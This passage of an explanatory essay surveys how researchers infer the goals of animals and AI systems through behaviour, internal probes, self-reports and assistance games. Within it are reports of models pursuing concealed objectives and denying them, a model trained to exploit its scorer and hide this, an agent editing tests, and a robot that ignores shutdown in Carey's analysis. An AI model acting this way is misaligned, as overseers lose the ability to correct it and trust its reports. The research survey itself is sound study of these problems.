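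Ruth and Ben could try to settle their disagreement by testing the mouse when they agree about what it wants. If it has had nothing to drink for a day, both may accept that it wants water. Suppose it then turns towards the water 80 per cent of the time. If it also turns towards what it wants 80 per cent of the time when it isn't thirsty, Ruth was right about its planner, and the original four turns make it 94 per cent likely that the mouse prefers cheese. Ben could still say that the mouse plans differently when it is desperate. Repeating the test with milder and milder thirst would make his explanation less plausible, but they would eventually have to assume that the mouse plans the same way when it makes its ordinary choices.

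## Looking for goals inside the system

Ruth and Ben predict the same turns, so watching more of them won't settle whether the mouse wants the cheese. They could look inside its head instead, but it isn't obvious what a given neuron represents, and they would first have to agree on what would count as finding a goal there.

A reasonable standard has four parts:

- An observer can read the information from some internal state.
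- The system uses that state in deciding what to do.
- Changing the state redirects the system's behaviour in the way the goal predicts.
- All this holds across different situations, including ones the observer did not use to find the state.

Even then, the state may be a belief rather than a goal. Suppose some of the mouse's neurons register which arm of the maze has cheese in it, and we alter them so that they register cheese on the right instead of the left. A mouse that wants cheese will now run right. A mouse that fears cheese also has to know where it is, so the same change will send it left. Both mice change direction because their beliefs have changed. To change a mouse's goal, we would have to leave its beliefs about the maze alone and change how it acts on them, so that it still knows where the cheese is but goes to the water.

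### Neurons that track value

In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between juices in varying amounts. They used the choices to work out how much the monkeys valued each drink relative to the others. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of apple juice and three drops of water, it values a drop of apple juice three times as much as a drop of water.

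*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes the three kinds of neuron found in the experiment. Some tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, some tracked the value of the juice the monkey chose, and some tracked only which juice it chose. Their activity did not depend on whether a juice was on the left or the right, so the neurons were not just preparing an eye movement.

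In later experiments that varied the delay before apple juice arrived or the effort needed to get it, neurons in the region tracked a value that combined the delay or effort with the amount of juice. This makes it less likely that neurons that seem to track the juice's value are simply measuring how much of it there is. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* also reports that neurons there respond to smells that signal a particular juice. This response weakens once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice and wants it less, even though the smell still signals the same juice.

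Other studies tested whether the brain uses this activity. Animals normally turn away from a food they have just eaten a lot of. Damage to the central part of the region greatly reduces this effect but leaves basic food preferences intact. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) found that a weak electric current raised the value monkeys put on individual offers and shifted their choices accordingly. A strong current made their choices more erratic.

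The evidence is more mixed on whether the finding holds across situations. A neuron's response to apple juice stays the same whether the alternative is grape juice or water. But the neurons adjust to the range of values on offer, so the same firing rate can represent a small value in one session and a large one in another. The results also differ between species. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018), Gardner, Conroy and colleagues switched off one part of the region in rats without affecting their choices, as they had earlier with another part. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020), Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues switched off part of it in mice and badly disrupted their choices. For monkeys choosing between juices, the evidence meets the standard well, but it identifies a preference among the offers, not a goal the monkey pursues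 from day to day.

### The maze network

In 2023, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* looked for goals inside the network that sometimes ran past the cheese to the corner. Activity about halfway through the network forms 128 grids, each laid out like a rough map of the maze. In 11 of them, activity was highest where the cheese was.

The researchers replaced the activity in those 11 grids with activity from other mazes and checked the network's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The move changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The researchers could often send the network to a spot they chose by raising just one of 32,768 numbers.

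Replacing the activity apparently changed where the network registered cheese, without changing its goals. When the replacement activity indicated cheese near the usual corner, the network went to that spot. When it indicated cheese far from the corner, the network didn't go there, but it often doesn't go to real cheese that far away either.

The researchers could also make the network more likely to go to the corner by adding a pattern to its internal activity. This is a better candidate for a change of goal, but they had found the pattern by comparing mazes whose top right-hand squares were at different heights. Adding it may therefore have changed only how the network represented the maze's shape.

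### An agent in a grid world

With a language-model agent, researchers can state the goal in the prompt and then check whether the agent's behaviour and internal activity fit it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The agent received a text map of a grid showing the walls, its own position and a goal square, and chose one move at a time. The 300 grids ranged from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and from completely open to mazes with only one route between any two points.

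In open grids, every move the agent made was among the best available, compared with two thirds of its moves in the most maze-like grids. The researchers then reflected and rotated the grids, flipped them along the diagonal, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected performance, so the agent probably wasn't relying on a habit such as heading for the top right.

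They also put keys in some of the grids:

| Grid | Runs in which the agent took the key | Runs in which it reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The key opens a door that blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| There is no door, so the key is useless | 17% | 98.9% |
| Two routes are equally short, and one has a useless key on it | 67.3% | 71.4% |

The grid without a door tests for a sub-goal in the same way as moving the cheese so that the doorway no longer helps. The agent usually left the useless key alone, but three quarters of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. It made few mistakes there, so this figure is based on a small number of moves. When the researchers removed the key from the grids with two routes, the agent reached the goal 75.5 per cent of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

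Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt. The agent may also have wrongly expected to find a door. Either way, an observer who read only the prompt would have had no reason to look for an attraction to keys.

The researchers studied what the agent represented about the grid using *probes*, small models trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. Just before the agent began to reason about its move, the better of two probes could identify the contents of roughly 70 to 75 per cent of squares. It labelled the true goal square correctly at least 83 per cent of the time, but often labelled its neighbours as the goal too. It was worse at finding walls. The agent seems to have represented roughly where it was and where its goal was.

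On average, 58 per cent of the agent's moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map that the probe decoded. This suggests that the agent was often trying to reach the goal with a mistaken picture of the maze. The figure probably overstates how often this happened, because a map with random errors would also make some wrong moves look right. Overall, the real grid predicted the agent's moves better than the decoded map did.

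After the agent reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 to 60 per cent. A probe that predicted the agent's next move improved from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Longer plans were easier to decode before reasoning, when the probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be right about once in a thousand tries, though guessing that the agent would keep going straight should do better than random. As it reasons, the agent may be turning a rough map and plan into a decision about the next step.

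None of this shows that the agent uses the information the probes read. To test this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the agent's activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The agent's moves changed only when they replaced every layer at once, either where the model processed the text of the grid or just before it gave its answer. Replacing every layer for the text of the grid is close to showing the agent a different grid. Replacing one layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. The study therefore provides good evidence that the goal's location can be read from the agent's activity, but little evidence that the activity the probes read guides its moves. Evidence that the agent represents the goal's location is also not evidence that it wants to reach the goal.

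### Preferences in larger models

The strongest evidence of something closer to wanting comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had two models, Gemma-3-27B and the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between pairs of tasks to carry out. From these choices they estimated a utility for each of several thousand tasks, a score for how strongly the model preferred it. They then trained a probe to predict a task's utility from the model's internal activity after it had read only that task.

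| | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities of new tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| The same, for topics left out of the probe's training | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Similar probes given only a separate model's encoding of the text did worse, so the probe was probably detecting more than each task's topic. The probe measures activity along a single direction, which Gilg and colleagues call the preference vector.

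If the vector tracks what the model prefers, the probe's scores should change when those preferences do. The researchers compared conversations in which Gemma carried out harmful requests with conversations in which it carried out harmless ones on the same topics. Normally, the probe scored the harmless conversations 4.52 higher. When the researchers told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe scored the harmful conversations 1.15 higher, while the probe that had only the encoded text still scored the harmless ones higher.

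The vector also affected Gemma's choices between two tasks. The researchers added it to the activity for one task's text and subtracted it from the activity for the other's. As they went from a strong push against a task to a strong push towards it, the chance that Gemma chose that task rose from about 1 to 99 per cent. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. The researchers had found the vector using only the ordinary assistant, but it worked on other characters too, raising their chance of choosing a task from about 5 to 95 per cent on average.

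This evidence meets all four parts of the standard for Gemma, at least for choices between tasks. It doesn't meet the standard for Qwen, the larger model, because the same method failed to steer Qwen's choices. The probe also failed to carry over between Qwen's ordinary assistant and a version of Qwen that further training had made sadistic. Characters that a model adopts on instruction may therefore share an internal scale that characters produced by training do not.

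The vector may also represent something broader than preference, such as general approval, since true statements scored higher on it than false ones. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger commercial model. These directions affect what the model writes, but an emotion concept isn't a goal either.

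Ben could accept all these numbers and still say that the vector measures dislike and that Gemma picks the tasks it dislikes. The researchers trained the probe on utilities they had fitted to Gemma's choices, so it depends on their assumption that the model chooses what it prefers. As with Alice's poker hand, looking inside would settle whether Ben is right only if we could label the parts without relying on that assumption.

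### A log of a system's thoughts

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes the more ambitious project of building a *thought logger*, a program that lists a system's most important *propositional attitudes* as they change. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the key is in the chest", and believing it, wanting it and supposing it are different propositional attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, an 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

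Chalmers thinks this will take decades, and that current methods are least developed for goals. To train a probe, researchers need examples with known answers. They have these for the positions of pieces in a game of Othello, but not for what a model wants. Gilg and colleagues used the model's choices as a substitute, which leaves their work open to Ben's objection.

Another method, the *sparse autoencoder*, breaks a network's activity into millions of features, only a few of which are active at a time, without researchers having to decide in advance what to look for. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. But most such features seem to stand for concepts rather than goals. If researchers saw that the features for "kill" and "humans" were both active, they couldn't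 tell from that whether the system was representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Another feature was active when the model flattered people, which it might do without having flattery as a goal.

Researchers could build a log of a software system's goals without first settling whether the system has a mind, because the log could record goals in a sense that doesn't require one, much like Chalmers's quasi-desires.

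### Does the search need behaviour?

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that researchers can't identify attitudes from internal states unless they also study how the system behaves in many different contexts. Their main example is a defence lawyer who treats her client as innocent throughout a trial without believing it. Both a belief and a working assumption would guide what she says in court, and a probe that found "innocent" in her head might not distinguish them. We could tell them apart by changing the stakes or the setting, for instance by asking her in private.

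The same problem arises with intentions. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it can choose the last word in advance, such as "hat", while an alternative such as "cat" still influences the line. The philosopher Williams takes this as evidence against a real commitment to "hat". Friedman and Duede reply that people who have made a plan often keep a second one open and let it affect how they carry out the first. The internal finding fits both readings, so to choose between them we need to know how the model behaves when its plan fails.

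They also draw on research into weakly electric fish, which change their electric signals to avoid jamming one another. Scientists had been applying electric fields to the whole fish until they watched it hunting and realised that such broad signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce signals that reach only a small part of the body. When the scientists applied these local signals, they found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

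Friedman and Duede are right that an internal state gets its label partly from behaviour. Gilg and colleagues' best evidence came from changing the character Gemma was playing and checking whether the vector changed along with the model's choices. But this is a reason to combine behavioural and internal evidence, and Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods can contribute. Even behaviour in varied contexts can fit more than one explanation equally well, as Ruth and Ben show, and a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently from usual in every context researchers set up.

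### What a goal classifier detects

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a probe for goals would find any. One method they criticise trains a classifier to use a network's internal activity to tell whether it was rewarded rarely or often during training. The method assumes that rarely rewarded networks are more goal-directed, but the classifier may learn to recognise how a network was trained, whether or not the network pursues any goals.

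They also argue that the same goal can take very different internal forms in different systems. To show this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights, but the classifiers did no better than chance.

This is a weak test of whether goals are readable. The small networks only sorted points into two groups, so they hardly had goals, and the classifiers used raw weights instead of activity. The result suggests that a probe trained on one system may fail on another, as happened between the two versions of Qwen. But an observer who wants to identify a particular agent's goals can train a probe on that agent.

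A goal may also depend on things outside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. If we label its internal state "cheese", we will be surprised when it runs to a lemon. Chalmers addresses this kind of problem by describing the state in terms of how the system itself picks things out, which in this case is "something yellow". With that label, we would predict that the mouse runs to lemons as well as cheese, and we can test this by putting a lemon in the maze.

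Goals may be harder to find because a system can have one without any internal state that represents it. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a 2024 study of mice in which neurons tracked how far the animal had got through a task, regardless of which goal it was pursuing. A mouse could reach the cheese by tracking its progress, without any neurons that represent cheese as its goal. Failing to find such neurons would therefore not show that the mouse had no goal.

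## What a system can say about its own goals

Suppose we ask a woman why she runs every morning, and she says she runs for her health. Her answer is good evidence of her reason only if she would probably have answered differently had her reason been different, and that depends on what produced the answer.

A runner who says she runs for her health may have *direct access* to her reason, in the way that she can tell when she has a headache. She may have inferred it from her own behaviour, for instance after noticing that she runs more in the weeks after a medical check-up. Or she may be repeating what runners usually say. Her answer could be true in all three cases. But if she inferred it, her answer adds little to what we could have worked out by watching her, and if she is repeating what runners say, she might say it even if she ran to get away from her family. Psychologists call it *confabulation*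 when someone gives a false explanation and sincerely believes it.

### How well people explain their choices

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In one of their studies, 52 people chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices much as a stranger would, from general ideas about why someone might make them.

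Ben Newell and David Shanks later suggested another explanation. People may have looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair as long as it seemed no worse than the last. Position would then have affected their choices only through this rule, which nobody asked them about.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues got people to explain choices they had not made. Participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the face they found more attractive in each. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but three times used a card trick to hand over the other one. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87 per cent of these swaps went unnoticed at the time, and 70 per cent were still undetected after the experiment. Some participants justified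 their choice by citing features that only the face they had rejected had.

Johansson and Hall called this *choice blindness*, and also found it in a supermarket. *Magic on the Menu* describes how they asked customers to taste two jams and choose a favourite. They then secretly turned over a double-ended jar, so customers tasted the other jam when they tried their favourite again and explained why they liked it. Customers noticed no more than about a third of the swaps.

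However, people may notice a swap without mentioning it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues had 41 people choose between photographs 30 times, and showed them the wrong photograph eight times. Participants mentioned 56 per cent of the swaps at the time and, after the researchers explained the trick, picked out 83 per cent of the rest. They could have worked some of these out afterwards from which picture they preferred, but their pupils had also widened at swaps they did not mention. Of the ten people who never mentioned a swap, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing them.

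This means that some apparent confabulation may be people going along with an experiment. It doesn't prove that Johansson and Hall's participants had noticed the swap, because Grassi and colleagues used no card trick and gave people five seconds to look at each picture before they spoke. Either way, a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the stated reasons produced the choice.

People do much better at reporting how much they care about things they are deliberately comparing. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between rental homes that differed in nine attributes, such as size and nearby traffic. Participants then estimated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these estimates with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlation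 was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a third study about films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when they were excluded.

To test whether people were inferring the weights from their own choices, the researchers showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accurate estimates. The observers' correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The choosers must have known something that the choices didn't reveal, and direct access to the weights is a plausible explanation. They might instead have relied on background knowledge about themselves, though observers who were similar to the chooser in age and background did no better than other observers.

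Morris and colleagues had told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, whereas the people looking at stockings had no reason to think about position, so both results could be right. People seem able to report how much weight they gave to things they considered, but may miss influences they never considered.

### Why a model's words need interpreting

We can often check what a person says against what she does. If she says an office is empty but knocks before going in, she probably doesn't believe it. In an ordinary conversation, a language model only produces text. If it contradicts itself, we have no obvious reason to take one statement rather than the other as its real view.

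Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, write that language models lack a strong distinction between action and utterance. They were studying how to test methods for detecting when an AI is trying to mislead people. Such a test needs statements labelled as honest or deceptive, and to label them, researchers must know what the model believes and wants. If we know two of three things about a system (its beliefs, its desires and its actions), we can often work out the third. With animals, we can usually guess the desires, such as food or safety, and infer the beliefs from the actions. With a language model, we may know neither its beliefs nor its desires. If it says "I want to be helpful", that is then another action to explain, and it could be a sincere report, a trained response, a line in a role or a way to gain trust.

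Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. When they gave it openly fictional roles, such as a secret service agent, and then told it to stop role-playing, it almost always said it was Gemini again. They suggest that Gemini may have believed it was Qwen. If so, its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake rather than role-play, though the wording alone doesn't show this. The wording of a model's statements about its goals likewise doesn't show whether the model believes them or is playing a role.

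One remedy is to study agents, whose actions can contradict what they say. A coding agent may say it wants to fix a bug while it edits the test that detects it. Another remedy is to change what the listener seems to believe. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door.

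### Stated costs and fitted costs

We can also compare what a model says about its priorities with many of its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* with four models and four medical problems: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants.

For each patient, they asked the model for the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, they asked it to diagnose the patient as ill, diagnose the patient as healthy, or defer the decision. They assumed that the model's decisions depend on three costs:

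$$\ell(a,\theta) = c_{FP}\,\mathbf{1}\{a=\text{ill},\ \theta=\text{healthy}\} + c_{FN}\,\mathbf{1}\{a=\text{healthy},\ \theta=\text{ill}\} + c_{D}\,\mathbf{1}\{a=\text{defer}\}.$$

Here $a$ is the decision, $\theta$ is the patient's true condition, and each $\mathbf{1}\{\ldots\}$ is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The penalties are $c_{FP}$ for a false alarm, $c_{FN}$ for a missed illness and $c_D$ for deferring. If the model assigns probability $p$ to illness, the expected penalties are $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ for "ill", $p\,c_{FN}$ for "healthy" and $c_D$ for deferring.

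Suppose $p$ is 0.2 and the penalties are 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed illness and 0.6 for deferring. Then the expected penalty is 0.8 for "ill", 1.0 for "healthy" and 0.6 for deferring, so the model should defer. If the penalty for a missed illness were only 2, "healthy" would have an expected penalty of 0.4 and would be the best choice. The researchers looked for the penalties that made each model's decisions most probable under the noisily rational rule, with $\beta$ fixed at 1 and penalties in place of values. Only the ratios between the penalties matter, since their overall scale can't be inferred from choices.

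They then asked each model what costs it would use, first for the medical problem in general and then for particular patients. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the model's own probabilities, gave the model's actual decision.

| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for particular patients | Fitted costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
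| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

The costs that GPT-5 stated with minimal reasoning predicted its decisions less accurately than picking one of the three decisions at random, which would match a third of the time. The models often overstated how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm, judging by the costs that fitted their decisions. They may have been repeating claims from medical texts.

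The comparison is biased towards the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to match the decisions. In some settings the models also deferred almost every time, which is easy to fit. But the fitted costs also did better in a harder test, in which the researchers told the models which costs to use. The models usually moved towards those costs but often fell short or overshot. When the researchers assumed that a model had fully adopted the costs, their predictions of how much its decisions would improve had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement, compared with 0.91 when they used costs fitted to its new decisions.

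The method still depends on self-report, because it uses the probabilities the model reports. Suppose a model seems indifferent between answering "ill" and "healthy" when it reports a 20 per cent chance of illness. We would conclude that it treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. If it was acting on a probability of 40 per cent, the correct figure would be 1.5 times. Yamin and colleagues found that random errors in the probabilities made little difference, but that doesn't rule out errors that always go in the same direction.

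A model may also have no single set of costs to report. Adding a probability to the prompt, even the model's own estimate, made the models defer less and substantially changed the fitted costs.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models the easier question of which attribute had mattered most in a choice. The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For the drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The researchers fitted a weight to each attribute and used the weights to predict choices in new problems. These predictions were right 80.4 per cent of the time, but models named the attribute that had the most influence according to the weights only 61.0 per cent of the time.

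Some of these mismatches occurred when the top two attributes had nearly equal influence. In such cases, the attribute the model named differed from the one with the largest weight 42 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent when one attribute was clearly ahead. To test which answer was better, the researchers took 314 mismatches and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute with the largest weight changed the choice in 59 per cent of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36 per cent. The models' answers were therefore informative, but the weights were usually a better guide to what influenced the choice.

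The researchers also asked the same models, in a new conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was without making a choice. The highest-scoring attribute matched the weights 61.3 per cent of the time, about as often as the attribute the models had named when choosing. So having just made a choice did not seem to give a model any extra insight into it. (The scorer was the same model, however, so it was not an outsider like the paid observers in the study of homes.)

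### Training models to report

A better test of self-knowledge would rule out both repeating the training data and inferring the answer from past choices. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose on behalf of 100 characters. For example, "Macbeth" always chose between flats, using five randomly generated weights for attributes such as ceiling height. The weights never appeared in the training data, and the models reported them in conversations that contained none of their choices.

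The reported weights correlated at 0.54 with the weights that GPT-4o actually used, and at 0.50 for the smaller model. Versions without this training could not guess the weights, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01. The researchers then trained the models on examples of accurate reports for half of the characters, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The correlations also rose for new characters whose preferences the researchers had not trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

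Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models were introspecting, because learning to make the choices may also have taught them to describe the weights behind those choices. The models were also answering as characters, so the results don't show that they can report their own goals.

A model may lie about its aims even when it could report them accurately. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) studied *hidden objectives*, which a model pursues but does not disclose when asked. They gave GPT-4.1 an ordinary job and a secret one. In one task, it had to book flights for conference visitors but use only American Airlines, even though other flights were far cheaper. The researchers instructed it to keep this confidential, and it always denied having a hidden objective when they asked.

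They then trained the model on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, wrongly half the time, and then truthfully said whether its answer had been correct. None of these exchanges involved hidden objectives. Even so, the trained model nearly always admitted to having a hidden objective when it had one, and claimed to have one when it didn't at most 1 per cent of the time. It revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. In three of the four tasks, giving it an innocent cover story didn't reduce what it revealed. The training also carried over to general questions about honesty, but less well to questions about harm. The training didn't stop the model from pursuing its hidden objectives.

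Disobedience may explain part of the effect, since confessing meant breaking an instruction. When the user's instructions conflicted with the operator's, the trained model followed the operator's 61 per cent of the time, down from 72 per cent. Li and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause. They also point out that the secret aims were in the prompt, so the results may not apply to aims acquired in training. A model needs to be honest to report an aim written in its instructions, but it doesn't need to know much about itself.

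In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of a model to have different habits, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. They then trained a small add-on that made each copy describe its own habit. They also tried the add-on on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the software that scored its answers, and to hide this. Across 100 questions, the model reported 16 of its 52 habits, compared with 2 without the add-on. But its answers never mentioned the aim behind all of those habits, which was to get high scores.

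The add-on also produces many false confessions, in which models claim habits they don't have, taken from the add-on's training examples. An observer would therefore have to check each confession against the model's behaviour before inferring an aim from it.

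## Specifying and checking the aims of AI agents

The developer of an AI agent has to tell it what people want and then find out what it actually pursues. The first task is hard because people rarely manage to write down everything they want. Asking the agent is not enough for the second task, because self-reports are unreliable.

### Treating a written objective as evidence

Suppose an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to stay off the grass where it can. She writes a reward function that works well in tests on dirt and grass. The robot then comes to a patch of lava. She never thought about lava, so her function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that optimises exactly that function may drive in.

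Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue from this example that a robot should treat a written reward function as evidence about the one its designer had in mind. *Inverse reward design* means working out the intended function from the written one. The robot assumes that the engineer was more likely to write a function if it led to good behaviour where she tested it:

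$$P(\tilde{R} \mid R) \propto \exp(\beta \, V).$$

Here $\tilde{R}$ is the written function and $R$ is the intended one. $V$ is how well the robot would behave in training, judged by $R$, if it followed $\tilde{R}$. This applies the noisily rational rule to writing reward functions, and $\beta$ represents the engineer's skill at writing them. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible $R$.

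Suppose the written function gives −1 for each step on dirt and 0 for lava. The direct route takes three steps on dirt and one on lava, and the way round takes eight steps on dirt. A robot that takes the function literally scores these routes at −3 and −8, so it drives through the lava. Now suppose the robot starts with a 10 per cent probability that the engineer would score lava at −100, and a 90 per cent probability that she would score it at 0. Her tests contained no lava, so the 0 she wrote is no evidence of how she would score it, and the probabilities stay the same. The direct route now has an expected score of −13, compared with −8 for the way round, so the robot goes round.

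If the chance had been only 2 per cent, the direct route would have been worth −5, and the robot would have taken it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot plan for the worst of the plausible reward functions, under which the direct route scores −103. This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that might be good, such as a giant pot of gold in their example.

In their simulations, this robot reliably avoided lava when it could recognise each type of ground. It also did well with only raw measurements and no label for lava. It did worse when a classifier had first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier labelled some of the lava as target.

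The method assumes that the engineer's mistakes are random. Suppose she did test the robot on lava, but she always underrates damage to robots. The robot would conclude that she doesn't mind it driving through lava, because the method assumes she would have noticed anything that went badly in her tests.

### Assistance games

A person can also correct a robot or show it what she wants while they work together. In an *assistance game*, the two act in the same environment and earn the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that helping her in this way differs from copying her goals. A robot that learns she wants coffee should help her get it, not start wanting coffee itself.

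In their example, a person needs paperclips and staples. She makes two items, in any combination, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially treats every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It assumes she makes two staples if $\theta$ is below a third, two paperclips if it is above two thirds, and one of each otherwise.

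She makes two staples. The robot concludes that $\theta$ is somewhere between 0 and a third, or a sixth on average, and compares its options:

| The robot makes | Expected value to her |
|---|---|
| 90 staples | 75 |
| 50 of each | 50 |
| 90 paperclips | 15 |

It makes 90 staples. If she knows how the robot reasons, she can sometimes do better by teaching it. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so if she were working alone she would make two staples. But the robot would then make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The same calculation favours one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). Standard inverse reinforcement learning would misinterpret her choice here, because it assumes that she acts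 as if nobody were watching.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) uses the same framework to analyse when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let her decide. Suppose it estimates a 60 per cent chance that its plan is worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is then worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If she would allow the plan only when it is good, waiting is worth 6 on average, so the robot has a reason not to disable the switch.

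The robot's reason to wait for the person's decision depends on her being fairly rational and on the robot being unsure what she wants. If she decided wrongly more than 40 per cent of the time, the robot would do better to act at once. If it were certain that the plan was good, it would gain nothing by waiting.

### The model of the human

The main objection to both methods is that they need a correct model of the human, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour alone can't supply one. If the robot in the office shared Ben's assumption that others choose what they want least, it would see her make two staples and then make 90 paperclips. More ordinary mistakes can do just as much harm, for example if the robot didn't realise that she made staples only because the wire for paperclips was out of reach.

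Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that programmers' errors can remove a robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. Suppose an error makes the robot 99 per cent sure that its plan is good, and it expects the person supervising it to decide wrongly 5 per cent of the time. The robot then calculates an expected value of 9.8 for acting at once and 9.4 for waiting for her decision, so it ignores the shutdown command, however bad the plan really is. Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on less of the system being correct, such as one small, verified module. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game will shut down when it should if several conditions hold, including that the person never asks for shutdown unnecessarily and that the agent knows what she has observed.

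The robot can also be wrong about whether she is trying to teach it. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure. Shape A needs a block at the side next. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot starts out 30 per cent confident in A, and the person, who wants A, puts a block at the side. If the robot assumes that she is only building, it expects this move every time from someone who wants A and half the time from someone who wants B. Its confidence in A becomes

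$$\frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5} \approx 0.46.$$

It still assigns B a higher probability, so it adds a block on top and finishes the wrong shape. She could not have prevented this by moving differently.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that expects a person to choose her moves to show it which shape she wants. It assumes that someone who wanted B would start on top, where A has no block, so it takes a block at the side to mean A. If people do choose their moves this way, the new robot never builds the wrong shape, while the old one does so 30 per cent of the time. But if people simply build, the new robot is wrong 35 per cent of the time, because half of those who want B start at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a person can always steer the new robot by changing her move, whereas nothing she does will make the old one build A. This is a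 good reply if she knows how the robot will interpret her moves.

### Assistance games in 2026

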